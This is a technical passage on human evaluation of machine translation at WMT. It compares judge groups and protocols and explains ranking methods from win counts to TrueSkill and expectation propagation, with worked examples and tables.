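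Two things weaken the comparison with WMT's own ranking. WMT's English-to-German judges were researchers and translators, not crowd workers, and they made only about 670 judgements per system. Freitag and colleagues estimate that even MQM needs about 950 judgements per system for that language pair, and 3,700 for Chinese to English, to reach a Kendall's τ of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data. Noise can explain some of the changes in rank among closely matched machines, but it is a poor explanation for Human-P's last place. The study also treats the MQM scores as the truth, though the professional translators who gave them may favour the work of other professionals.

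The two professional panels agreed much less on single segments than on systems. Their segment scores correlated at a Kendall's τ of about 0.5, even though each score was the average of three professionals' ratings. Ignoring ties, this means the panels ranked about three-quarters of translation pairs in the same order.

Läubli and colleagues found the same effect of expertise when two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked three English versions of 299 Chinese sentences: a professional translation, the output of a machine translation system whose developers had reported parity with human translators, and the output of Google Translate. The researchers and one translator were native speakers of Chinese, and the other translator was a native speaker of English with fluent Chinese. The study converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which the next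 section explains. The translators' rankings put the human translation significantly ahead of the better machine system, by 1.05 points. The researchers' rankings put it 0.38 points ahead, which was not significant. The translators also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, but agreement was low in both groups, and with only five judges the result could depend on who they were.

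### Eleven times as long, seven times as many errors

Popov and colleagues argue that current campaigns don't give judges enough time. They chose eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024, one human and seven from the top-rated machines, covering 497 segments. Thirteen professional translators, who had passed an editing test and an interview, judged them under a new protocol called RATE. The translators marked each error, sorted it into one of ten categories or "other", and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. Then they scored accuracy and fluency separately on scales of up to 100. A larger control group of native Russian speakers with advanced English used ESA. They didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The table compares both groups with WMT's ESA judges on the same material.

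| | WMT judges, ESA | Control group, ESA | Translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Of these, major | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Of these, minor | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Groups of systems told apart, by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems told apart, by error penalty | 4 | 5 | 8 |

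For RATE, severities 4 and 5 count as major, and 2 and 3 as minor. The remaining 0.33 errors per translation had severity 1.

The translators' care made judging slow. At their median time per translation, they would need 418 hours to go through all 3,976 translations once, which is more than the 336 hours of usable work done on all eight language pairs at WMT in 2012. At the WMT judges' pace, the same pass would take 38 hours.

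The control group found five times as many errors as WMT's judges under nominally the same protocol, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of judges may matter more than the protocol. The evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the judges, because the instructions and layout may also have contributed. The control group's guidelines included examples of major and minor errors specific to English and Russian, and its screens showed all eight translations of a segment together. No group worked under both protocols, which Popov and colleagues attribute to cost.

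### Whether more errors means better judgement

Judges who list more errors may notice more, or they may have a lower threshold for what counts as an error. The major errors are the best evidence that they notice more. The control group and the translators, working separately, found almost the same number of major errors per translation, 1.68 and 1.74, while WMT's judges found 0.22. The two groups are unlikely to have invented seven out of eight major errors at the same rate, so WMT's judges probably missed many real ones.

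The step from the control group to the translators is less convincing. Of the 1.32 extra errors that the translators found per translation, 0.93 were minor, 0.33 had severity 1 and only 0.06 were major. The guidelines reserve severity 1 for "issues that some translators may not interpret as mistakes". Much of the extra detail may therefore reflect the translators' taste.

The overlap between the groups supports the same conclusion. The translators marked 65% of the errors that the control group had marked, and the control group marked 52% of the translators'. Either the translators, who were more careful, missed about a third of the errors the control group found, or about a third of the control group's marks were unjustified. We can't tell which from the counts alone. Popov and colleagues also report that the translators caught 90% of the errors marked by WMT's judges, but this figure overstates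 the agreement because a translation in which WMT's judges marked nothing counts as 100%. If they marked nothing in half the translations, the overlap on the other half would be 80%. Some overlap is also accidental, since the translators marked nearly five errors per segment and the segments average only about 35 words and punctuation marks.

Two automatic error-markers found 33% and 44% of the errors the translators marked, while WMT's judges found 21%.

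The extra marking did not change the order of the systems much. On each system's 0–100 score, with RATE's accuracy and fluency scores averaged, WMT's judges and the translators order 25 of the 28 pairs the same way, and the same three systems come last for all three groups. The changes are at the top, where the human translation moved from third place among WMT's judges to first among the translators, level with the best machine. That rise depends on how quality is defined, since the translators put the human translation first for fluency (87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine) but third for accuracy (80.8 against 83.7).

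Popov and colleagues then had two more control-group judges score every translation. Tripling the data corrected one disagreement with the translators, over two machines whose scores had been 0.04 points apart. The human translation still scored three points below the best machine, whereas the translators had scored the two equally. Averaging removed the noise but not the difference between the groups, which may have come from the judges or from ESA's instruction to score how much of the meaning survives.

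### The limit on predicting one judgement

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a single verdict, however good its estimate of quality. If a model knows exactly what share of judges would prefer the left translation, the right one, or neither, its best prediction is the most popular verdict. The probability that two judges picked at random agree is the sum of the squares of the three shares, which averaged 0.568 in 2012. The largest share is always at least the sum of squares, and when that sum is 0.568, the largest share is at most about 73% (with the other two at 13.5% each). So such a model would have predicted between 57% and 73% of individual verdicts correctly.

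A model that also knew each judge's habits could do better. A judge repeated their own earlier verdict 67% of the time that year, so by the same reasoning the ceiling for such a model is between 67% and 81%. Models that learn about individual judges, or give some of them less weight, could not have exceeded that ceiling on those data.

Noise also limits how well any model can predict scores from 0 to 100. In the 2021 crowd data, a model that predicted the true quality of every translation exactly would typically have missed individual scores by 26 points, and its predictions would have correlated with them at √0.23, or 0.48. If the noise is independent between judges, the correlation rises to 0.61 against the average of two judges and to 0.87 against the average of ten. A test set with one judgement per translation therefore understates how well every model predicts true quality.

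## Ranking systems from comparisons: win counts, Hopkins and May, TrueSkill

From 2008 to 2016, WMT's organisers turned thousands of five-way rankings into one ordering of the systems for each language pair. They first split each ranking into its ten pairwise comparisons, which they treated as if they had collected them separately.

The ten pairwise comparisons in a ranking of five translations are not independent. A judge who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. Without ties, ten independent comparisons could come out in 1,024 ways, but five translations can be ordered in only 120. Counting all ten comparisons at full weight therefore makes the results look more certain than they should.

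### Counting wins

Until 2011 the organisers scored a system by the share of its comparisons that it did not lose:

score = (wins + ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that this formula favours systems that resemble their competitors. In the 2010 English-to-Czech task, CU-Bojar (Bojar's own entry) won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, and PC-Trans, a commercial program, 62.1%. But PC-Trans won more of them outright, 49.4% against 45.0%. Judges tied CU-Bojar in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-Trans in 13%, probably because CU-Bojar's output was more often close to that of other entries. Bojar and colleagues recommended dropping ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. On the published percentages this gives 56.7% for CU-Bojar and 56.6% for PC-Trans, so the two systems were practically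 level and the treatment of ties had decided their order.

Hopkins and May (2013) restate the problem as a thought experiment in *Models of Translation Competitions*. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, so that each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie in the rest. Counting ties as wins, both score 2/3. If B's developers enter the same system again under another name, B always ties with its copy, and its score rises to 5/6 while A's stays at 2/3.

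The organisers also counted comparisons with the human reference, which they had mixed in to catch careless judges. The reference won or tied about 96% of the time, so a system that happened to be compared with it often could score lower. Bojar and colleagues correlated each system's score with how often it had appeared on the same screen as the reference. The correlation was clearly negative for English to German (−0.43) and English to Spanish (−0.41), close to zero across all eight language pairs together (−0.11), and positive for Spanish to English (0.34).

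For 2012, Callison-Burch and colleagues excluded both the references and the ties. The new official score was the share of all a system's remaining comparisons that it won. This score still depends on how often a system happens to meet each opponent. The table shows two invented systems, A and B, that do equally well against every opponent but meet those opponents at different rates.

| Opponent | A: wins / comparisons | B: wins / comparisons | Share won by each |
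|---|---|---|---|
| A strong system | 6 / 20 | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Each other | 20 / 40 | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| A weak system | 80 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| All comparisons pooled | 106 / 160 = 66% | 66 / 160 = 41% | |
| Average of the three shares | 53% | 53% | |

Pooling puts A 25 points ahead because most of A's comparisons were against the weak system. WMT's judges had noticed a similar effect a few years earlier, when the organisers showed the standings live and did not let participants rank their own systems. When a team with one of the best systems did a lot of judging, it saw its rivals rise in the standings, because its rankings never compared them with its own system.

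The last row of the table shows the fix, which the organisers call Expected Wins. It takes a system's share of wins against each opponent separately, then averages the shares.

score(i) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ over opponents j of wins(i, j) / (wins(i, j) + wins(j, i))

Expected Wins estimates the chance that a system beats a randomly chosen opponent when there is no tie. Sakaguchi and colleagues date its official use to 2012, but that year's findings name the pooled ratio as official, and Bojar and colleagues adopted Expected Wins in 2013. One weakness is that it counts a pair of systems that met ten times as much as a pair that met a thousand times. In 2013, for instance, one French-to-English system entered late and had far fewer judgements than the rest.

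The draw matters very little in practice if the organisers pick opponents at random and collect enough data. In Koehn's simulation, described earlier, the pooled ratio put 13.2% of system pairs in the wrong order after 10,000 comparisons, and Expected Wins put 13.1% in the wrong order. After 50,000 comparisons, both were wrong on 6.4%.

### Orderings that contradict themselves

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, had a more basic objection to scoring each system on all its comparisons, because the scores of rival systems then rest on different sentences, opponents and judges. He preferred to compare two systems using only the judgements that ranked them against each other.

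His example has four systems, A to D, that judges always rank in that order. B is compared with A three times and with C and D once each, so it wins two of its five comparisons. C is compared with A and B once each and with D twice, so it wins two of four. The score used until 2011 therefore places C above B, although judges always prefer B to C. Ranking the systems by their head-to-head results avoids this mistake.

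This is seldom possible with real results. Lopez examined 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011 and found cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in all but nine. Eight of those nine had only a handful of systems. The ninth was English to Czech in 2011, where the system CU-Marecek beat every other entry head to head but came third in the official ranking. For the 16 tasks with cycles, Lopez searched for the ordering that overturns the fewest judgements, weighting each pair of systems by the margin of victory. Over all 25 tasks, his orderings overturned 396 judgements, against 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the ratio without ties.

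The ordering that overturns the fewest judgements isn't necessarily the best one. Callison-Burch and colleagues constructed a case where A beats B 100 to 0 and beats C only 60 to 40, while B and C split their meetings evenly. Placing B above C overturns as many judgements as placing C above B, although C did far better against A. The English-to-German results of 2012 contain a real example. Lopez's method put the system RBMT-4 first because it had won 45% of its meetings with one leading system and lost 42%, and had tied with the other. Neither result was a statistically significant win. Every method that counted wins put RBMT-4 third, behind both.

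A single head-to-head result is also weak evidence. In 2010 CU-Bojar lost to CU-Tecto by 29 wins to 37, with 15 ties, yet scored higher overall. When Bojar and colleagues had six people rejudge the 63 sentences used in that comparison, CU-Bojar won by 125 judgements to 118, and all six people agreed on only 24% of the sentences.

In Koehn's simulation, Lopez's method misordered 17.6% of pairs after 10,000 comparisons, about a third more than counting wins did. The simulation favours counting wins to some extent, because Koehn gave every system one true average quality, so any cycle in his data is noise. If some systems really beat particular rivals despite being weaker overall, no single ordering can be right. Lopez concluded that the organisers should reconsider publishing a complete ordering.

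### Hopkins and May: a story of how a judgement arises

By 2012 the organisers were publishing five different rankings of the same English-to-German systems. Hopkins and May saw no way to choose between them by argument, so they proposed testing each analysis by how well it predicted judgements that had not been used to produce it.

For each pair of systems, Hopkins and May want to estimate the probability that a judge prefers the first, prefers the second or declares a tie, averaged over the texts and judges that matter to the organisers. They call this relative ability. Unlike a ranking, it shows how much the systems differ. Suppose one system is much better than three others that are almost equal. An ordering that puts the best system second and keeps the other three in the right order has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking. An ordering that puts the best system first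 but shuffles the other three may score only 0.4, although its mistakes are too small for anyone to care about.

To estimate relative ability, Hopkins and May wrote down how a comparison might come about:

1. Each system has an ability, which is the average quality of its translations. Across systems, abilities follow a normal distribution around 0.
2. Each translation has its own quality, drawn from a normal distribution around its system's ability. The standard deviation, σ_a, is the same for all systems.
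3. A judge who compares two translations perceives each one's quality with some random noise added, with standard deviation σ_obs.
4. If the two perceived qualities differ by less than a radius d, the judge declares a tie. Otherwise the judge prefers the one that seems better.

In their example, a poor system with ability −0.6 produces a translation of quality −0.3, and an above-average system with ability 0.4 produces one of quality 0.2. The judge perceives the first as −0.42 and the second as 0.35. The gap of 0.77 is wider than the radius of 0.5, so the second wins.

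Sakaguchi and colleagues later ran this model with σ_a = 0.5, σ_obs = 1 and d = 0.5. The difference between two perceived qualities then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.25 + 1)), or 1.58. The above-average system would beat the poor one in 62% of comparisons, tie in 20% and lose in 17%. Two equally good systems would tie in a quarter of comparisons. Upsets are common in this model, and so are cycles among closely matched systems.

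The psychologist Louis Thurstone explained preferences between two things in this way in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. Standardised tests such as the Graduate Record Examination use similar models, as do public chatbot leaderboards, which rank language models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

The model also accounts for the strength of a system's opponents, because a win over a weak system raises the estimate of the winner's ability less than a win over a strong one. To estimate the abilities, Hopkins and May used Gibbs sampling, which starts from a guess and repeatedly redraws each unknown given the current values of the others. They published no code, so Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote their own version. It goes through the comparisons one at a time and draws a quality for each translation from its system's current distribution.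 If the draws contradict the judge's verdict, it moves them apart until they fit. Suppose the judge preferred A, but the draws are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. A should be ahead by 0.5 but is behind by 0.2, so the program raises A and lowers B by half of the 0.7 shortfall, to 0.45 and −0.05. After each pass over the data, a system's new ability is the average of its qualities.

Hopkins and May compared their model with simpler ones by perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a sequence of outcomes. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each actual verdict. Lower is better, and a model that always gives each of the three verdicts a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. The simpler models included versions of the win-counting score, converted to probabilities. Hopkins and May's model had the lowest perplexity on the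 data from 2010 and 2011. On the 2012 data, from which the organisers had removed the references, it was almost indistinguishable from two of the win-counting versions. Its advantage was mainly on data where the competitors were very unequal in quality.

Hopkins and May's model was also less sensitive to bad judging. They trained the models on unfiltered crowd judgements from 2010, when crowd workers agreed with one another 46.6% of the time and experts 65.8%. Their model did almost as well with these as one of the win-counting versions did with the expert judgements. It was near its best after only about 1,000 comparisons. For the disputed English-to-Czech task of 2011, it placed CU-Marecek, CU-Bojar and a third system so close together that any order would be arbitrary.

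### TrueSkill

TrueSkill is a rating method that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006 for matching players on Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted it for WMT, treating systems as players and judges' verdicts as game results. Like Hopkins and May's model, it gives each system a mean ability μ, but it also keeps a variance σ², which measures how uncertain that mean is. It processes the comparisons one by one and adjusts both numbers after each.

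Take a comparison between systems 1 and 2. Let β² be the variance of a single performance around a system's ability, and ε the margin within which a game counts as a tie. First compute

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂², t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c, e = ε/c

If system 1 wins, the updates are

μ₁ ← μ₁ + (σ₁²/c) × v
μ₂ ← μ₂ − (σ₂²/c) × v
σ² ← σ² × (1 − (σ²/c²) × w), for each system with its own σ²

where v and w measure how surprising the result was. With N for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point under it, a win gives

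v = N(t − e) / Φ(t − e)
w = v × (v + t − e)

and a tie gives

v = [N(−e − t) − N(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]
w = v² + [(e − t) N(e − t) + (e + t) N(e + t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

(Sakaguchi and colleagues print the first term of the last formula without its square. Taken literally, that would make the variance grow after some ties, and they state that it always shrinks.)

If the favourite wins, v is small and the means hardly move. After an upset, v is large and they move further. After a tie, v is negative if system 1 was ahead, so the two means move towards each other. The mean moves further for a system with a large variance than for one whose ability is well established.

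Suppose systems A and B both start with mean 0 and variance 0.25, β² is 0.25, and the tie margin is 0. Then c² is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 and t is 0. If A wins, v is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80 and w is 0.64. A's mean rises by 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, B's falls by the same amount, and each variance becomes 0.25 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.64) = 0.21. The table shows three possible results of a second comparison, starting from these values.

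| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Variance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A wins | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| then A wins again | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| or B wins | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.18 |
| or they tie (margin 0.25) | +0.11 | −0.11 | 0.16 |

After A wins the first game, a second win for A moves each mean by 0.12, while an upset by B moves each by 0.24. The upset leaves B ahead by 0.07, although each system has won once. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead by 0.07. A calculation that used both results together would rate the systems equally. TrueSkill goes through the data once and keeps only a mean and a variance for each system, so it cannot use the second result to revise what it inferred from the first. Methods that pass messages back and forth over a factor graph, described in the next section, can do that.

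For game players, giving more weight to recent matches is sensible, since people improve. The systems at WMT do not change during a campaign. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore set to zero a parameter called τ, which allows abilities to drift, and made β grow with the amount of data:

β = 0.025 × (number of comparisons) × σ²

A larger β makes c larger and every step smaller. For 1,000 comparisons and a variance of 0.25, β is 6.25. A first win then moves a mean by about 0.02 instead of 0.20, and after one win each the later winner leads by only about 0.0001. But β no longer measures what it was supposed to, which is how much a system's translations vary from one sentence to the next. That variation can't depend on how many judgements the organisers collect.

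### Which method predicts best

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Expected Wins and with their version of Hopkins and May's model on the 2013 data, which cover ten language pairs. They trained each method on 400 to 6,400 comparisons, then used it to predict the verdict (first better, second better or tie) in 2,000 comparisons that researchers had made. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

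| Training data | Comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and crowd workers | 400 | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| Researchers and crowd workers | 6,400 | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| Researchers only | 400 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Researchers only | 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

TrueSkill is ahead in every row, by up to 2.4 percentage points when data are scarce. With 6,400 researcher judgements, the three methods are within 0.2 points of one another.

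Some of TrueSkill's lead may come from the way it chose comparisons. Expected Wins and Hopkins and May's model learned from comparisons that Sakaguchi and colleagues had sampled at random, whereas TrueSkill selected its own, favouring closely matched systems. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the data were chosen. The figures in the Hopkins and May column may also be somewhat too low, because Sakaguchi and colleagues implemented a simpler version of the model than a full Gibbs sampler.

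The models rank differently on perplexity than on accuracy. Hopkins and May's model had a lower perplexity than TrueSkill with researcher data only, and about the same perplexity with all the data. Expected Wins gives no probability to ties, so it has no usable perplexity. Accuracy depends only on which verdict a model gives the highest probability, while perplexity depends on the probabilities of all three verdicts. Sakaguchi and colleagues preferred accuracy, partly because perplexity can only be approximated from limited data.

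Both models turn a difference in ability into probabilities by treating a band of differences as ties, and the researchers tuned the width of the band for each measure. For perplexity the best width was usually 0.3 or 0.5. For accuracy it was between 0.001 and 0.1, which leaves ties with almost no probability. The accuracy test therefore shows little about how well the models handle ties, the issue that started the argument over win counts. The perplexities all lie between about 2.8 and 3, so the models do at best only slightly better than one that gives every verdict the same probability, which scores 3.

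#### The ceiling for system pairs

All three methods predict a judge's verdict using only which two systems were compared, so each makes the same prediction for that pair on every sentence. Such a method is most accurate when it predicts the most frequent verdict for each pair, and Sakaguchi and colleagues calculated that this would be right 52.5% of the time. TrueSkill's accuracy of 49.7% is within three points of that limit.

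The real limit may be slightly lower if the researchers took the most frequent verdicts from the 2,000 test comparisons themselves. A task with 13 systems has only about 26 comparisons for each pair, and in so small a sample, which of the three verdicts is most common depends partly on luck.

Better estimates of the systems' abilities can thus add almost nothing to the accuracy of predictions. But the highest accuracy possible from knowing only which two systems are compared is below the 57% to 73% that the previous section gave for a model of each pair of translations, although those figures come from another year and another mix of judges. Most of what can still be predicted depends on the sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues also named this as what the methods lack, since judges look at the translations and none of the three methods uses them.

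#### Using the whole screen at once

TrueSkill can also treat a screen of five translations as one game with five players instead of splitting it into ten comparisons. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches. With 400 games each, five-player games gave better predictions than two-player games (49.2% against 47.9%), because each contains far more information. With 400 comparisons each, which is only 40 screens of five, the five-player version did worse (45.9%), so ten comparisons from one screen are evidently less informative than ten from separate screens. By 6,400 comparisons the difference had disappeared, and the researchers judged WMT's practice of splitting screens into pairs to be good enough.

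### Grouping systems that cannot be told apart

When two systems are practically level, a complete ordering suggests a difference that the data do not support. Since 2013 the organisers have published groups, using a method from Koehn. They sample the comparisons with replacement, drawing as many as in the original set, then score and rank the systems. They do this 1,000 times and discard each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks. The remaining ranks form the system's range, and systems with overlapping ranges go into the same group.

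In the 2013 French-to-English task, the first system had a rank range of 1 to 1 and so formed its own group. The next two systems both had a range of 2 to 3. The three after them had ranges of 4 to 5, 4 to 5 and 5 to 6. These three share a group because their ranges overlap at fifth place, although the first of them scored 0.573 and the last 0.541.

Koehn had tested the method in his simulation, with 15 systems and 40,000 comparisons. It formed 4.7 groups on average, compared with 1.7 from a sign test on each pair of systems. However, a system's true rank fell outside its range 2.0% of the time instead of 0.9%, which is still below the 5% that the method allows. His simulated comparisons also came in sets of ten from screens of five, and the ranges remained reliable there despite the dependence between comparisons. Real judging adds dependence that he left out. Lopez notes that judges saw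 three consecutive sentences from the same document, and that some systems may be consistently better or worse on particular documents.

Sakaguchi and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the 13 French-to-English systems, running TrueSkill 100 times and discarding the top two and bottom two ranks. TrueSkill separated the systems into more groups than either of the other methods did from the same number of comparisons. The order of the systems was the same after 1,000 comparisons as after 25,000, but the rank ranges were much narrower with 25,000. They conclude that 25,000 comparisons give useful groups. The organisers had used roughly 80,000, more than three times as many, to form eight groups with Expected Wins. Part of this reduction again comes from how TrueSkill chooses which systems to compare, which a later section covers.

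### WMT adopts TrueSkill, then stops ranking

*Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes the kind of contest between ranking methods that Hopkins and May had called for. The organisers compared three methods on held-out judgements and chose the most accurate, TrueSkill. They also stopped hiring crowd workers and relied on researchers. The campaign collected 328,830 comparisons, down from 942,840 the year before. The organisers put the reduction at about 75%, but their totals give 65%. Comparisons per system fell less, by 53%, because fewer systems took part. The organisers reported that the groups of systems were still reliable.

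TrueSkill remained the official method for two more years. WMT used it again in 2015, but remarked that a total ordering of systems is "somewhat bogus". *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) lists problems with the rankings themselves that a decade of refinements had not solved: judges agreed too little, ranking took an immense amount of their time, and it scaled badly as more systems entered. WMT (2016) reports that 150 judges spent 939 hours on that year's rankings, nearly three times the usable labour of 2012.

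The organisers tried Direct Assessment alongside the rankings that year. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, argued for using it alone. Its results correlated highly with those from ranking, and it seemed likely to produce good groups of systems in half the time or less. Ranking took roughly eight hours per system, with about 100 sets of three screens at five minutes a set. Direct Assessment would need perhaps 500 scored translations per system, sometimes more, and 500 take about two and a half hours. A system's score also no longer depends on which other systems it happens to be compared with.

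## Estimating a score for each translation from a few ranks

Expected Wins and TrueSkill predict the same quality for every translation a system produces. Hopkins and May gave each translation its own quality, but used it only to estimate the systems' abilities. Metric developers and post-editors need to know the quality of each translation, but WMT's rankings provide little evidence about it.

### One comparison, step by step

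A factor graph is a diagram for calculating with many connected unknowns. Its circles are the unknown quantities. Its squares are the factors, the terms that connect them, and multiplying all the factors together gives the joint probability. Frank Kschischang, Brendan Frey and Hans-Andrea Loeliger described the general method of calculating on such a graph, the sum-product algorithm, in 2001. It passes messages along the lines between circles and squares. A message is a probability distribution for one unknown, and two rules produce it:

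- From an unknown to a factor: multiply the messages that have arrived from all its other factors.
- From a factor to an unknown: multiply the factor by the messages from its other unknowns, then sum over every value those other unknowns could take.

The product of all the messages that reach an unknown is its posterior.

Suppose system 1 produced translation A from the first section ("The doctor advised the patient to stop taking the medicine"), system 2 produced the clumsy translation B, and one judge preferred A. Under Hopkins and May's model, the graph has seven unknowns: the ability of each system, the quality of each translation, the judge's perceived quality for each translation, and the difference between the two perceived qualities. Hopkins and May used a standard deviation of 1 for abilities, 0.5 for the quality of a system's translations and 1 for the judge's noise. The calculation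 below leaves out ties.

1. The prior for each ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. A translation varies around its system's ability, which adds a variance of 0.25. Before the verdict, A's quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25.
3. The judge's noise adds 1, so the perceived quality has a variance of 2.25.
4. The difference between the two perceived qualities has a variance of 4.5, or a standard deviation of 2.12.
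5. The judge preferred A, so the difference must be positive. The factor for the verdict cuts off the half of the bell curve below zero. The remaining half has a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 1.28.
6. Half a bell curve soon becomes unmanageable when other messages multiply it, so the algorithm replaces it with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance.
7. This curve still includes the message that came down in step 4. Dividing that message out leaves the verdict's own contribution, a normal curve with a mean of 2.66 and a standard deviation of 1.60. The verdict counts as if the judge had called A better by 2.66, give or take 1.60.
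8. The result goes back up the graph. It picks up the same noise as on the way down, and at each unknown it multiplies what the prior already gave.

| | Before the verdict | After: system 1 and A | After: system 2 and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the system | 0 ± 1.00 | +0.38 ± 0.93 | −0.38 ± 0.93 |
| Quality of the translation | 0 ± 1.12 | +0.47 ± 1.01 | −0.47 ± 1.01 |

Four fifths of A's gain (0.38 of 0.47) comes from the higher estimate of its system. Only 0.09 is specific to this translation.

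Step 6 is the core of expectation propagation. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013; first published in 2001) shows that matching the mean and variance gives the normal curve closest to the true shape. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel applied the same step to games in *TrueSkill*, and the functions v and w in the previous section are the closed-form results. Their graph links a player's skill to the player's performance in one game, with nothing in between. That suits games, where each performance happens once. A translation stays the same when a second judge reads it, so its quality needs its own circle, and each new judgement adds a perceived quality linked to that circle.

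### Going back over the data

TrueSkill never returns to an earlier result, so the later winner finished 0.07 ahead in the previous section's example, even though each system had won once. Expectation propagation keeps each verdict's contribution separate, as in step 7, so it can remove the first verdict's contribution, recalculate it using the second verdict, and put it back. One more pass over both verdicts reduces the gap to 0.003. Minka reports that four or five passes are typically enough.

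A graph for a whole campaign also has loops. If two systems meet on two segments, a message can travel from one system to the other through the first segment and return through the second. The same evidence is then counted more than once, and the result is approximate even where every curve is normal. Minka proves that expectation propagation always has a stable solution when the approximating curves belong to a standard family such as the normal. There may be several such solutions, though, and the algorithm can fail to reach any of them. In his example of failure, the true posterior had three peaks, which no single normal curve can represent. The preferences modelled here always give a posterior with one peak, so that failure is unlikely.

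### What ranks leave open

Suppose the judge prefers translation A to B on the doctor sentence, and P to Q on another sentence. The probability of each verdict depends only on the difference in quality between the two translations compared. Adding ten points to both A and B changes neither probability, so the data can't show whether A is better than P. The same is true of any constant added to the scores of all translations of one sentence, so a test set of 3,000 sentences leaves at least 3,000 constants undetermined.

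Translations of the same sentence can also be unconnected. In the 2013 French-to-English task, each sentence had 13 translations and about three screens, each showing five of them. Two random screens share at least one translation 96% of the time, which connects them. But three random screens leave out about three of the 13 translations on average, so those translations have no rank.

A judge's ranking of two translations shows which one the judge preferred but not by how much. If A won its only comparison with B, a larger gap between their scores always makes that result more probable, so the comparison alone sets no upper limit on the gap. In the worked example, only the prior kept A's estimate at 0.47.

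Difficult sentences cause the most practical trouble. The best of five useless translations of a hard sentence gets the same credit as the best of five excellent translations of an easy one. Adding a difficulty term for each sentence doesn't help, because the term cancels out of every comparison and the rankings can't move its estimate from the prior.

Models compensate for these gaps by using information from a system's other translations, a few absolute grades, or the wording of the texts. Each approach requires an assumption that cannot be tested with the ranks.

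### How many judgements a translation needs

Even with the constants settled, one judgement says little about a translation. Suppose the system's ability is known and a judge gives the translation a number instead of a rank. The reliability of the average of k such ratings is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the system's translations:

reliability = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_obs²/k)

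With Hopkins and May's settings, σ_a² is 0.25 and σ_obs² is 1. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, and it takes 16 ratings to reach 0.80.

Ranks contain less information. To make the judgements comparable, the table gives the average share of the uncertainty about a translation's quality that each one removes, assuming that the systems are equally good.

| Judgements of the translation | Reliability |
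|---|---|
| One comparison with one other translation | 0.06 |
| One place among five translations | 0.13 |
| One rating | 0.20 |
| Two ratings | 0.33 |
| Four ratings | 0.50 |
| Sixteen ratings | 0.80 |

A comparison is weaker evidence than a rating, partly because the other translation's quality is also uncertain and partly because the judge says only which translation is better. Reaching 0.80 would take about 27 screens of five translations or nearly 60 single comparisons, if the opponents were new each time. The 2013 judges ranked each translation about once.

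Splitting a screen into ten comparisons hides this weakness. Each translation appears in four of the ten, and Hopkins and May's model draws new judge noise for every comparison, as if four people had read the translation. But a judge who misreads a translation once makes the same mistake in all four comparisons. By a rough calculation, the model would remove about a fifth of the uncertainty, the same as for a numeric rating, although the screen justifies removing only an eighth.

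All these figures follow from settings that Hopkins and May tuned on the 2010 data for German to English and English to German, not from measurements of how much translations or judges vary. Separating the two kinds of variation requires repeated judgements of the same translations. If judges compared each translation only once, the predictions would depend only on the sum of the two. Swapping the settings, so that translations have a standard deviation of 1 and judges 0.5, would then predict the same verdicts but raise the reliability of one rating from 0.20 to 0.80. One measurement comes from the 2021 crowd scores, where differences between translations accounted for 23% of the variance, which implies 14 ratings for a reliability of 0.80. That share also includes differences between systems, so translations by a single system would need more ratings.

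### Borrowing from the system's other translations

Because system ability is shared across segments, system 1's translations on every segment inform the estimate for A. This assumes that a system's translations scatter around the same average quality on every segment, which is false for a system that is good at news and bad at chat.

Sparse data also make it hard for a poor system's translation to outrank a good system's. Hopkins and May's example has two systems, with abilities of 0.4 and −0.6. If one judge prefers the poor system's translation, the estimate for the good system's translation falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the estimate for the poor system's rises from −0.60 to −0.40, which leaves the good system's translation 0.6 ahead. Four judges in a row would have to prefer the poor system's translation before the model ranked it higher.

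This calculation is correct for judges as noisy as the settings assume. But users of item scores often want to find the bad translations that good systems produce, such as one that reverses a doctor's advice, and the model pulls the scores of those translations towards the system's average. A metric that only recognised which system wrote a translation would also agree well with these scores.

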